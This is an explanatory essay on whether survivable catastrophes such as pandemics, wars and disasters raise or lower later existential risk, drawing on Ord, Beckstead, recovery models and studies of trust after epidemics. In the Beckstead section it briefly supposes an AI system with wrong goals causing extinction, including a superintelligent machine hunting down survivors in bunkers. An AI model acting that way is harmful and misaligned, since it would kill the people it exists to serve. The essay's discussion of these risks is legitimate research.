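# Do catastrophes short of extinction raise or lower later existential risk?

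## What are existential risk factors and warning events?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Existential risk is the probability of such an event over a stated period, often a century. Most writing on existential risk deals with direct causes, such as an engineered pandemic, an all-out nuclear war or a large asteroid. Disasters that humanity survives may also affect the risk. A world war or a severe pandemic could weaken governments and make rival states more hostile, so that they handle the next danger badly. It could also frighten people into building protections they would otherwise have put off. The terms for the harmful effect come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), while those for the protective effect are looser and draw on medicine and the study of accidents.

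### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential for desirable development. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, judged the two definitions essentially equivalent, since an extinct humanity has no potential left.

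An event can kill most people without being an existential catastrophe. Bostrom illustrated this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the 99% war and the total one was bigger, because the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. The 99% war would leave about 80 million of today's roughly eight billion people alive. If their descendants rebuilt civilisation, the war would be by far the worst event in history but not an existential catastrophe.

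Bostrom thought that one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually, even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail. Greaves describes a scenario in which a war or pandemic reduces a much smaller population to subsistence and advanced technological civilisation never returns. The death toll could be the same in a collapse followed by recovery and in a permanent one, and the difference lies in what happens over the following centuries.

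A non-extinction catastrophe is an event that kills or disrupts on a very large scale without itself being an existential catastrophe. All catastrophes in history so far have been recoverable. Speaking to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord estimated that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, or between 5% and 14% of the people in the world. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, calls dangers of this sort "endurable" because people can recover from the damage or find ways of coping with it, whereas a "terminal" danger annihilates or irreversibly cripples its victims.

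The boundary is a little blurred, because at the time of a collapse nobody can be sure whether it is permanent. Partly for that reason, Greaves leans towards defining an existential catastrophe as an event that wipes out a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and suggests 50% or 90% as a reasonable threshold. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. On this definition, a disaster that raised later risk far enough would be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived. Realistic cases fall well short of this. For example, if a war raised the later risk from one in six to one in five, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would drop from 83.3% to 80%. If the value of the future depends only on avoiding catastrophe, the war would reduce its expected value by about 4%.

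### Risk factors and security factors

Researchers usually divide existential risk by cause, such as asteroids or pandemics. Ord proposed a second way of dividing it, modelled on public health, where researchers can estimate both how much illness heart disease causes and how much would be avoided if nobody smoked. An existential risk factor is a condition or event that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, usually through its effect on other risks. An existential security factor lowers that probability, and Ord's tentative example is better education. The reference entry *Existential risk factor* notes that other writers have used similar concepts for human extinction specifically.

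To measure a risk factor, Ord compares existential risk as it stands with existential risk if the factor were at its lowest possible value:

contribution of the factor = P(catastrophe, with the factor as it is) − P(catastrophe, with the factor at its minimum)

His main example is war between great powers. He puts total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, or 16.7%. He guesses that guaranteeing no great-power war in that time would remove something like a tenth of this risk, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. That would lower the risk from 16.7% to 15.0%, so the threat of great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points.

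Ord thinks that all natural risks together cannot be much above one in 10,000 per century, which is over a hundred times smaller than the war figure. Both inputs to the war figure are his own judgement, and nobody can test them. The measure does provide a common unit for comparing work on preventing war with work on deflecting asteroids. But the contributions of different factors overlap, so adding them up counts some of the risk twice.

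How much a risk factor matters depends heavily on the size of the risks it acts on. Ord made this point about climate change, which he suspects does more harm by straining governments and international relations than through any direct route to extinction. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance of extreme warming that would multiply the risk from natural pandemics by ten. If that risk is only one in 10,000 to begin with, the expected addition is less than 0.005 percentage points. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is one in 30, and a factor that raised that risk by a tenth would add about 0.33 points, some seventy times as much. He guessed that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage points in total as a risk factor, but admitted that he was sketching combinations of numbers and that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk rate it higher.

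Ord also called the concept of a risk factor dangerous, because almost any social problem affects existential risk somehow, and people who already want to work on a popular cause can use the concept to relabel it. Showing that a problem is a large risk factor, rather than just a risk factor, requires an argument about which risks it changes and by how much.

### Conditions, events and hazard rates

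Ord's 1.7 points are the risk added by a century under the threat of great-power war, averaged over futures in which a war comes and futures in which it doesn't. They don't measure the damage that a war itself would do. The threat is a standing condition, distinct from the event of a war, because states that expect to fight build weapons and stop cooperating even if no war starts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of such a war this century is one in three. If all the added risk came from actual fighting, a war that broke out would add about 5 percentage points. If half came from tension alone, the war would add about 2.5.

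Some of that would be the chance that the war itself destroys humanity, which is not an effect on *later* risk. Ord's figure is also a net one, so if a war frightened the survivors into lasting cooperation, that benefit would already be subtracted. We can't tell from the figure how much harm and how much protection went into it.

A hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. It helps in following an effect through time. Ord uses one in an argument about natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the hazard of extinction had been a constant 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. The natural hazard must therefore have been much lower than 1% per century, at least if it has not been rising.

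An existential risk of one in six per century, spread evenly, is about 0.18% a year. Few people would notice a danger of that size from one year to the next, yet over ten centuries it would leave humanity only a 16% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe short of extinction could raise or lower the yearly risk, and the duration of the change matters as much as its size.

### Warning events, near misses and inoculation

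A warning event is a harmful or alarming event that leads people to guard against something worse. The more common term is "warning shot", which Ord applied to Covid-19 in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk on how the risks had changed since his book. An event that doesn't lead people to take precautions is not a warning event, even if it alarmed them or could have taught them something.

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not, because of luck or a safeguard that worked. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is the obvious example. President Kennedy, whom Greaves quotes, put the chance of all-out nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The crisis was also a warning event. Wiblin and colleagues recount that Kennedy and the Soviet leader Khrushchev had found the delays in their communication dangerous, so they set up the "red telephone" system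 to write to each other directly.

Many near misses have no such result, and a near miss can warn only the people who hear about it. A US airman has claimed that during a false alarm, also in 1962, two of his colleagues had orders to shoot a lieutenant if the lieutenant kept refusing to abort his missile launch.

Inoculation is the claimed effect by which surviving a smaller catastrophe leaves a society better protected against a larger one, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. This is a stronger claim than warning because it requires more than a response. The protection has to work against something bigger than the event that prompted it, and it has to last until the bigger event arrives. A response can fail to prevent even a repeat of the same accident. In 2007 the foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research facility through a badly maintained pipe and caused an outbreak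 in the UK. Investigators traced the leak, repairs followed and the laboratory got its licence back, but two weeks later there was another leak.

Protective measures can also backfire. Wiblin and colleagues cite an example from Ord's book, Japan's biological weapons programme in the Second World War, which was inspired by a treaty against such weapons. The reasoning was that if the Western powers felt the need to outlaw these weapons, they must be especially good to have.

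### One pandemic, two effects

A single event can be both a risk factor and a warning event. Ord thinks Covid-19 was never an existential risk but had implications for such risks in both directions. People united against a common threat for only a few months before the response polarised along existing national and political lines. The World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control, which he had held in high regard, fell well short of his expectations. More encouragingly, scientists produced several different vaccines within a year, when the expert consensus had been that this would take at least two. The pandemic also made global catastrophes much easier to imagine.

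Some of this is a change in what people know rather than in the danger itself. Ord makes this distinction about climate change. Cutting emissions lowers the risk, while better evidence about how strongly the climate responds can show that the risk was lower all along. Similarly, a health agency that fails in a pandemic may have been weak for decades. In that case, the pandemic revealed a risk without adding to it, and the discovery could even help if someone fixes the agency. Polarisation that grows during the crisis is more likely to be new damage.

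Predictions that the pandemic would prompt action to reduce later risk were too hopeful. Ord saw a "newfound willingness to act" at a seminar during the pandemic, according to a report by NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, but he was disappointed by the time of his later talk. Biosecurity specialists had expected a burst of spending followed by neglect, and had planned how to protect the money once memories faded. Instead, there was no burst, and spending against future pandemics was weak in the UK and weaker in the US.

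A hypothetical pandemic shows how the two effects could trade off. The baseline is Ord's one in six, or 0.18% a year. Suppose the pandemic weakens governments, so that they handle every danger worse, and this raises the total existential hazard by 30% for 20 years. Suppose it also leads states to build a network that sequences all the genetic material in samples of waste water and airport air, a method Ord favours because it could detect a new pathogen before anyone falls ill. If the network halves the risk from engineered pandemics, which is about a fifth of the total on Ord's estimates, it cuts the total hazard by 10%.

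If the network runs for 60 years, the two effects cancel and the century's risk stays at about 16.7%. If governments cut its funding after 20 years, the risk rises to 17.3%. If the network lasts and the governments recover within five years, the risk falls to 16.0%. These inputs are hypothetical, not estimates, but they illustrate a difference in scope that could well hold in reality. Damage to governments affects many risks at once, while a safeguard built after a pandemic mostly helps against pandemics, so the safeguard has to last longer or work better to offset the damage.

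Whether a catastrophe short of extinction raises or lowers existential risk on net could matter a great deal. Bostrom, who counts future lives equally with present ones, argued that even for an act that saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk would almost certainly outweigh the direct benefit, and he left open whether that effect would be "positive or negative". For catastrophes that humanity survives, the net effect may depend on the kind of event. Because there are no past existential catastrophes to count, the evidence has to come from intermediate effects, such as whether people trust one another and their governments less after a disaster, whether fighting follows, and whether anyone builds safeguards and keeps funding them.

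## How could a catastrophe that humanity survives change the long-run future?

In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Beckstead (2015) argued that the harm from a catastrophe could continue even after humanity recovers. He worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted to explain why it funded work on disasters that would kill much of the world's population as well as on those that might kill everyone.

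Beckstead was answering a view he associated with the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On this view, the very long-term future outweighs everything else morally, and humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction with its prospects roughly unchanged, so people who care about the long run should work almost entirely on preventing extinction. Beckstead accepted the moral claim but disputed the claim about recovery.

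### Why the total risks could be similar

Beckstead calls a chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people a "level 1" event, and one that ends in human extinction a "level 2" event. He thinks that for almost every cause, level 1 events are much more probable. A nuclear war that wrecks the world economy is much likelier than one whose nuclear winter kills everybody, for example. He also thinks that civilisation would probably recover from a level 1 event but might not do so fully. The long-run loss to expect from level 1 events is then:

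expected loss = P(level 1 event) × share of the future's expected value lost if one happens

The share is 100% for extinction, so level 1 events can produce the same total with a much smaller share if they are much more probable. Beckstead guessed that the two totals are "in the same rough ballpark".

He did not estimate the share. The table shows how large it would have to be, based on median estimates from a 2008 survey reported in Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). The last column is the chance of extinction divided by the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a billion people but leaves survivors.

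| Cause | Over a billion dead | Extinction | Share of value a survived catastrophe must cost for the totals to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| All wars | 30% | 4% | 15% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 25% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% | 100% |

These are old guesses, and subtracting one median from another is only approximate. Beckstead's threshold is also lower than a billion deaths, which makes level 1 events more probable but includes milder ones that presumably do less lasting damage. Still, the table shows that the premise about probability isn't sufficient on its own. It nearly is for natural pandemics, where a survived catastrophe would only have to destroy 1% of the future's expected value. For engineered pandemics, it would have to destroy a quarter, which is a large loss for an event that most people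 survive.

Beckstead makes a possible exception for AI, because an AI system with the wrong goals might be about as likely to cause extinction as to cause a lesser disaster. He quotes Luke Muehlhauser, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who pointed out that people in stocked bunkers could survive a nuclear war or a pandemic, but a superintelligent machine could go looking for them.

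Even if extinction-level and smaller catastrophes matter about equally in total, they may not deserve similar funding. In the comments under GiveWell's post *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, the researcher Carl Shulman agreed with the main argument but distinguished total importance from the value of additional work. He wrote that institutions mostly give extinction no extra priority for its long-run effects and that there was almost no scientific literature on nuclear winter, so cheap opportunities might remain in work on the extinction-level part of each risk. Beckstead replied that the two levels looked about equally neglected when he went through the risks one by one. For instance, engineered pandemics got little attention at either level, and he had earlier found limited potential in building more disaster shelters. Shulman accepted that neglect was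 only one factor among several.

### The sapling and the historical record

Beckstead's general reason for doubting full recovery is that nobody knows why incomes, science, democracy and tolerance have advanced faster in the last few centuries than ever before. The historian David Christian told him that industrialisation in some very general form was essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between people and generations. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, thought it required an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which no country would have developed antibiotics or nuclear reactors.

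Beckstead compares humanity to someone looking after a sapling, who has little experience with saplings and doesn't understand how they work. If this person cuts off 40% of the branches, or leaves the sapling without water for 20% longer than ever before, they can't be confident that it will still grow into a great redwood, even if it is certain to survive the shock.

The analogy gives good reason to doubt that a catastrophe humanity survives would leave the long-run future unchanged. It is weaker evidence that the change would be harmful, because an owner who knows so little can't rule out that the tree will do better. To conclude that the change would be harmful, Beckstead also needs his claim that recent progress has been exceptionally good. If things are going unusually well, a large random disturbance is more likely to make them worse than better.

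Progress has continued despite terrible events, which seems somewhat reassuring. Beckstead estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 3–5% of the world's people, the First World War 1–4% and the Second World War 2–4%. But a level 1 event could be far larger, and he notes that the Second World War might have ended less favourably. The Black Death was much worse, killing 17–45% of the world's people by his estimate (5–14% by Ord's), but it came before the period of rapid progress and so couldn't have interrupted that progress.

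Colin Rust, a reader of the GiveWell post, pointed out that historians usually describe the Black Death as good for the survivors' social progress, at least in Western Europe. Labour was scarce, so wages rose and serfdom weakened. Beckstead answered that this doesn't tell us what a similar death toll would do to a modern society. That seems right, but for the same reason the Black Death is also weak evidence that such a catastrophe would be harmful in the long run.

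### How survivors could end up in more danger

A catastrophe could change the long-run future most directly by stalling science. Beckstead thinks that innovative science depends on know-how that researchers pass on in person, on talented students and on supportive institutions, and that relatively few places have all of these. A catastrophe that hit those places hardest could stop progress for decades or even end scientific culture. Humanity would then be exposed to other risks for longer before it developed protection against them.

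The danger of a stall depends mostly on which threats remain during it. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, thought that survivors who could share innovations and grow at the rate of early farmers would regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. At Ord's upper estimate for natural risks, one in 10,000 per century, the chance of natural extinction in that time is only about 2%, although a small and scattered population would be more vulnerable than his figure assumes. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30 per century, so they are a bigger threat in a single century than natural risks are over the whole 20,000 years. A stall is therefore most dangerous if people keep their existing weapons but lose the ability to invent defences. Beckstead thought this possible, because using and spreading an existing technology is different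 from creating a new one. A society that lost all its advanced laboratories would be poorer but would also have fewer ways to destroy itself.

A catastrophe could also favour authoritarian rule, either by weakening open societies more than their rivals or by letting a regime take power while institutions were weak. Technology might then make authoritarian rule permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody else died.

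Another danger is a return to war between states. Beckstead cites the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of researchers, as an example of what hostile states can do. A similar programme with later technology could produce a level 2 event, and humanity might already be weakened when it came. The same worry applies to nuclear weapons. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, agreed that a war fought with current arsenals is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. But he noted that the number of warheads peaked at over 70,000 during the Cold War, against 14,000 when he wrote, and that economic growth since that peak would let states build far larger arsenals in a new arms race.

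Finally, less careful people might end up in charge of dangerous technology. Beckstead thinks advanced AI with the wrong goals would be a significantly greater risk if scientists developed it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world. He has the same concern about genetic enhancement and deliberate changes to the climate, where a mistake might be impossible to reverse.

These dangers may occur together. On the GiveWell blog, Rust gave the example of the First World War, which was too small to be a level 1 event but arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. Estimates that treat each catastrophe in isolation will leave out such links.

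### Could a catastrophe make the future safer?

Beckstead lists three possible benefits that people suggested to him in conversation. A level 1 event might work as a warning and prompt preparations against extinction. If modern civilisation does more harm than good, for example through its treatment of animals or the environment, interrupting it might be an improvement. And a catastrophe might set industry back further than science and social progress, so humanity would be more mature when it faced the most dangerous technologies.

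His main reply to the hope that catastrophes serve as warnings is that people react to the specific kind of danger they have experienced. Advocates of biosecurity often cite the 1918 influenza, but it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. This matters because weakened governments handle every danger worse, as in the earlier hypothetical pandemic. On Ord's estimates, even if the survivors completely eliminated the risk from engineered pandemics, a 25% rise in all the other risks would cancel the gain. A real warning would achieve much less, so even a modest rise in the other risks could outweigh its benefit.

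Sören Mindermann argued in the GiveWell comments that the 1918 influenza was a poor test because it was not a problem of global coordination, whereas many other catastrophic risks probably are. He thought a level 1 event caused by states failing to cooperate was more likely to help society avoid later failures of cooperation, even if the physical danger was different. Beckstead doubted this because coordination failures have probably played a major part in many devastating wars, and he thought it unlikely that those wars had done much to prepare the world to cooperate on climate change.

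Both men were stating intuitions, and the founding of the United Nations after the Second World War gives some support to each. Center on Long-Term Risk cites it as a case of inoculation, since the organisation's purpose was to prevent similar wars. Governments later negotiated climate treaties under the United Nations, so an institution built against one danger became useful against another, but it didn't make them willing to cut emissions quickly. Institutions created after a catastrophe may therefore help with new problems even if the sense of urgency doesn't carry over. Estimating how often this happens would require studying the history of reform after disasters.

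In response to the complaint about modernity, Beckstead argued that progress has been clearly good on balance and that there are far less harmful ways to correct its problems than letting hundreds of millions of people die. On extra time, he argued that it is hard to prepare for a technology decades ahead because nobody knows yet what work it will require. Having good people and institutions in charge should help whatever the technology turns out to be, and a catastrophe could easily make them worse.

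Mindermann replied that people and institutions might improve during the extra time, as they have over recent centuries. Beckstead agreed that this was possible but saw no reason to expect a level 1 event to slow technology more than it slowed social progress. If both slow equally, humanity develops each dangerous technology later, but with people and institutions no better than they would have been without the catastrophe.

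### Which premises carry the argument?

Permanent failure to recover is not enough on its own to support Beckstead's claim, at least on the estimates of people who have studied the question. The philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* puts the chance of recovery at 95% or higher with current natural resources, and below 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* quotes both figures. If 5% of the survivable catastrophes in the table ended in permanent failure to recover, the loss would be about half the loss from extinction for nuclear war and a fifth for engineered pandemics. Even this assumption is generous to Beckstead, because MacAskill was writing about a collapse of civilisation, and many events that kill a billion people would not cause one.

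Some writers doubt that even extinction would be final. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* puts the chance that Earth would never again produce a species as capable as humans at about 0.05%, assuming that evolving one takes 132 million years on average and that about a billion years are available. The Center on Long-Term Risk guessed that another species would have only about a 10% chance of colonising space. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because they are so far apart.

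Most of Beckstead's case therefore has to depend on catastrophes from which civilisation recovers, but with worse prospects than before. Research on collapse has paid less attention to these. Luisa Rodriguez, for instance, studied whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction and left indefinite stagnation for separate work.

*Fruit picking as an existential risk* offers a simple model of what comes after recovery. A civilisation that can destroy itself must survive until it has spread to other stars, and its chance of doing so is

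P(success) = (1 − *r*)^*N*

where *r* is the yearly risk of collapse and *N* is the number of years it needs. Suppose that *r* is 0.1% and that the dangerous period lasts 120 years, of which about 80 have passed since the first nuclear weapons. Our civilisation's chance is then 0.999^40, or 96%. The author expects each new civilisation to take longer because its predecessors have used the easiest resources. If the next one needs 16 times as long, its chance falls to 15%, which makes the collapse about 84% as bad as extinction.

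That result depends mostly on the factor of 16, which the essay's author thinks is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. Rodriguez and Shulman have suggested that rebuilding might be as easy as the first time, or easier, because so much refined material would be left over. Even without the resource problem, survivors who rebuilt at the original speed would have to go through the full 120 years, including the 80 that humanity has already survived, and the formula puts their chance of success at 89%. Beckstead said that if a catastrophe merely set back the clock and history replayed itself, it might not change the long-run outcome. On this model, such a catastrophe would take away about 8% of humanity's chance of success, or 21% if the yearly risk is 0.3%.

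That assumes the survivors have learned nothing. If the memory of the collapse led them to cut the yearly risk to a third, their chance would be the same 96% as ours, and any larger cut would leave them better off. So whether the collapse helps or hurts their chance depends on how well inoculation works, which the model doesn't estimate. The author accepts that the essay's argument is irrelevant if advanced AI arrives in not much more than a decade and either kills everyone or solves humanity's other problems.

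A civilisation that recovers could also end up with different values. Aldred (2022), in *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, asked readers to imagine 100 worlds in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers completely. He guessed that values would end up worse in 50, similar in 20 and better in 30. One respondent said 69 worse and one better, while another leaned slightly towards better. Much of the disagreement was over whether today's values are unusually good, which must be true for the sapling argument to work. David Manheim saw no reason to think that our history had been lucky, and expected most modern values to survive if fewer than 99% of people died.

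Worse values would matter less if all surviving civilisations eventually converged on a good future. Bostrom suggested that many might. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi call such convergence unlikely because, for example, a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care. They imagine a world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% less valuable. If a future without either problem is worth 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. A frightened public might well demand such a government after a catastrophe. Existential risk would then fall, but so would the expected value of the future. Beckstead's total includes losses of this kind, so he could be right that level 1 events damage the long-run future even if they don't raise later existential risk.

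Beckstead saw more room for a catastrophe to raise existential risk than to lower it, though he admitted that this judgement would be hard to justify formally. In a reply to Mindermann, he explained that he expected civilisation on its current course to be reasonably well prepared for extinction-level threats. Someone who accepts Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk could reason the same way, since most possible futures would then be good and a shock could more easily make things worse than better. Someone who thinks that humanity will probably fail could draw the opposite conclusion. Mindermann noted that people who expect institutions to mature too late might even regard a level 1 event as the only way to gain enough time.

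## Do epidemics and natural disasters reduce trust?

Beckstead and Mindermann disagreed about whether a catastrophe would leave people and institutions better or worse at handling the next danger. Nobody has data on a disaster of the size they had in mind, but economists and political scientists have studied how smaller disasters affect trust. Social trust is the belief that most people can be trusted, and political trust is confidence in governments, leaders and elections. The same disaster can raise one and lower the other.

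Political trust matters for later risk because governments need people to comply. Blair, Morse and Tsai surveyed Liberians during the Ebola epidemic and found that those who distrusted the government were less likely to take precautions at home or keep their distance from others. *A Cross-National Analysis of Trust and Support for Pandemic Response Measures* (2025) found that political trust predicted support for policies to manage the health risks of COVID-19. Social trust helps strangers cooperate when nobody is forcing them to.

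More trust isn't always safer, since a public that trusts a reckless government may help it act recklessly. These studies also cover only the trust of ordinary citizens, not trust between rival governments, which matters for arms control.

### The 1918 influenza and social trust

Because nobody surveyed social trust in 1918, Aassve, Alfani and colleagues (2021) inferred it in *Epidemics and trust* from the answers Americans gave decades later. Children inherit some of their parents' trust or distrust, so the answers of emigrants' descendants should partly reflect how trusting people were in the home country when their ancestors left.

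The researchers used Americans' answers to a long-running General Social Survey question about whether most people can be trusted. They sorted about 15,000 respondents by country of origin and by whether their ancestors had emigrated before or after 1918. The survey doesn't record when the ancestors left, so the researchers estimated it from respondents' birth years, allowing 25 years per generation. Children of immigrants counted as "before" if they were born by 1918, and grandchildren if they were born by 1943. After adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics, the researchers had two levels of trust for each of 18 countries, one for each group. They could then check whether trust had fallen further in the countries where influenza killed more people.

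Each additional influenza death per 1,000 inhabitants lowered trust by 1.4 percentage points. This is a large effect, since the average country lost 7.4 people per 1,000 and about 44% of respondents' answers were trusting. Before the pandemic, trust trends were no different in the countries that influenza later hit hardest.

Aassve and colleagues think people lost trust in one another because they saw institutions and neighbours fail. In rural Kentucky, the Red Cross reported that sick people were starving because the healthy were too frightened to go near them. In a column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their work, the researchers also mention rumours that enemy spies were spreading the infection. The effect was larger in countries that had stayed neutral in the First World War, at 2.2 points per death. The researchers suggest that people there understood the pandemic better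 without wartime censorship.

There were many respondents, but the main estimate comes from only 18 changes in trust, one per country, and the model fits eight coefficients to them. Without the control variables, the effect is half as large, at 0.7 points per death. The effect still appeared in a long series of checks, including one that left out Mexico, which had unusually high mortality.

Emigrants may also differ from the people who stay behind. If influenza changed who emigrated, the descendants would give a misleading picture of the home country, and the study has no data to test this. Emigration dates are rough too, since about 86% of the "before" group were fourth-generation Americans, whose ancestors could have left long before 1918. Limiting both groups to 25-year windows reduced the estimate to 1.1 points.

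The researchers found no effect on trust in the US federal government, but this is weak evidence about whether people in Spain or Norway lost confidence in their own leaders. The study is decent evidence that a very deadly epidemic can damage social trust for a generation or more, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Epidemics since 1970 and political trust

The data on political trust is much better. *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy, 2024) used Gallup polls from 2006 to 2018, with about 750,000 respondents in some 140 countries. Gallup asked people whether they had confidence in their national government and in the honesty of elections, and whether they approved of their country's leadership.

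Earlier research suggests that people form lasting political attitudes between the ages of 18 and 25. For each respondent, the researchers therefore calculated the average share of the population that epidemics had affected during those years. They then compared people of different ages within the same country.

The most exposed respondents had lived through years in which epidemics affected an average of 3.2% of the population. Compared with people who had no exposure, they were 5.1 percentage points less likely to have confidence in the government, 6.2 points less likely to approve of the leader and 7.2 points less likely to think elections were honest. On each question, about half of all respondents gave the trusting answer. The effect was strongest among people aged 26 to 35 and had nearly disappeared about two decades after exposure. Exposed people were also less likely to vote and more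 likely to join peaceful demonstrations.

These figures describe an extreme case, because most people had far less exposure. They also shrink when the study compares only people whom Gallup interviewed in the same country and year, so that everyone was judging the same leaders. In that comparison, the coefficients in a slide version of the study, by Aksoy, Eichengreen and Saka, imply a loss of only about 1.6 points of confidence in government at the highest exposure.

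The effect was more than twice as large for people who had lived through an epidemic under a weak government, meaning one with little unity, legislative strength or popular support. According to the slides, the highest exposure would lower confidence in the weakest quarter of governments by about 16 points and in the others by about 4. The obvious explanation is that weak governments handle epidemics badly. The researchers had no international data on how governments responded to past epidemics, so they checked this indirectly and found that weak governments were slower to act against COVID-19. People exposed to epidemics also had less confidence in their health system. Exposure to non-communicable disease had no such effect on political trust.

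If this is right, a badly handled epidemic could make the next one harder to handle. VoxEU's *The political scar of epidemics* warns of a spiral in which poor health policy causes distrust, which then makes health policy less effective. In a companion study, Eichengreen and colleagues found that exposure to epidemics also reduced trust in scientists, and that this distrust was associated with lower child vaccination rates. Such distrust would plausibly weaken protection against a later pandemic even if the government had improved in the meantime.

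The West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 provides some evidence that a good response can raise trust. Flückiger, Ludwig and Önder found that trust in the president, parliament and police rose more in the regions with more Ebola, particularly where the government had responded well. They found no strong effect on social trust. However, Koren and Weidmann (2025), in *Infectious disease outbreaks drive political mistrust*, matched outbreaks of diseases that spread from animals, including Ebola, to surveys in dozens of African states, and found that people who had experienced an outbreak trusted the political establishment less. This was especially true of the president, parliament and ruling party, according to *Beyond health*, AlphaGalileo's summary of the study. The results may differ because the typical outbreak gets a worse response than Ebola eventually did in the areas where trust rose.

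Comparisons between regions can also miss a change that affects the whole country. In *Beyond outbreak zones*, a student thesis on Sierra Leone, Lippe (2026) found support for a nationwide shift in how people judged their government, regardless of how much Ebola there had been nearby. The thesis is weak evidence on its own, but any comparison between regions could have this problem.

### Why did only one study find an effect on social trust?

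*The Political Scar of Epidemics* found no effect on social trust, which seems to conflict with the 1918 result. Scale could explain the difference. The 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, while the database of modern epidemics includes outbreaks with as few as ten deaths. People can also blame an outbreak on a bad government without becoming afraid of their neighbours.

The Gallup study would miss a loss of social trust that was equal for everyone in a country, because it compares people who were young during an epidemic with compatriots who were older or younger at the time. The 1918 study compares whole countries, so it could detect such a loss.

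The 1918 result may also be partly a fluke, since it is based on so few countries. The case that epidemics can damage political trust therefore seems considerably stronger than the case that they damage social trust.

### Storms, earthquakes and floods

Some natural disasters seem to bring people together. *Do Natural Disasters Enhance Societal Trust?* (Toya and Skidmore, 2014) compared countries over time and found that social trust tended to be higher where disasters such as storms were more frequent. Toya and Skidmore suggested that frequent storms give people the need and the opportunity to work together. *Natural disasters and indicators of social cohesion* (Calo-Blanco et al., 2017) used differences in earthquake exposure across Chile and over time, and found that several measures of social cohesion rose after a big earthquake and then slowly declined in quieter periods.

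Other studies find that disasters reduce trust. *Trust Shaken* (Carlin, Love and Zechmeister, 2014) studied countries whose states differed in capacity, and linked earthquake damage to lower interpersonal trust where the state was weak. In their review of this literature, Aassve and colleagues list earthquakes and floods among the disasters that reduce trust, citing Toya and Skidmore's work as part of the evidence. So even a study best known for a positive effect doesn't find one for every type of disaster.

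Differences in study design may explain some of the disagreement. Average trust in a country can rise after a disaster because millions of people saw others helping, even if those who lost their homes became less trusting. A study comparing victims with non-victims in the same country would find lower trust among the victims.

Disasters also differ in whether people can safely gather to respond. After a storm, neighbours can clear roads and rebuild houses together, but in an epidemic they might infect each other. This may be a reason not to expect the solidarity that follows a storm to follow a pandemic.

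### Trust before and after COVID-19

For COVID-19, unlike the 1918 flu, researchers have surveys of the same people before, during and after the pandemic. The best long-run evidence comes from Germany, where *From rally to reality* (Zoch and Wamsler, 2024) followed 6,501 people from 2017 to 2022 and measured their trust in nine institutions on a scale from 1 to 4. In the first winter of the pandemic, average trust was 0.14 points above its earlier level, or about a third of a standard deviation. This rise, which political scientists call a rally-around-the-flag effect, lasted until at least early 2021, but a year later average trust was 0.09 points below its pre-pandemic level.

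Trust in Germany's core political institutions, such as the federal government and parliament, dropped sharply from its peak but was still higher than before the pandemic. The nine institutions also included banks, the police, the press and social media, and trust fell below its earlier level most notably for the police and social media.

The University of Oldenburg's *How the Covid-19 pandemic has affected political trust* describes a later study by Zoch that extended the data to 2023, with five interviews from each of 7,008 people. According to LIfBi, a German institute for educational research, trust in the police never returned to its pre-crisis level. The institute suggests that people became more critical of how the police enforced curfews and bans on assembly.

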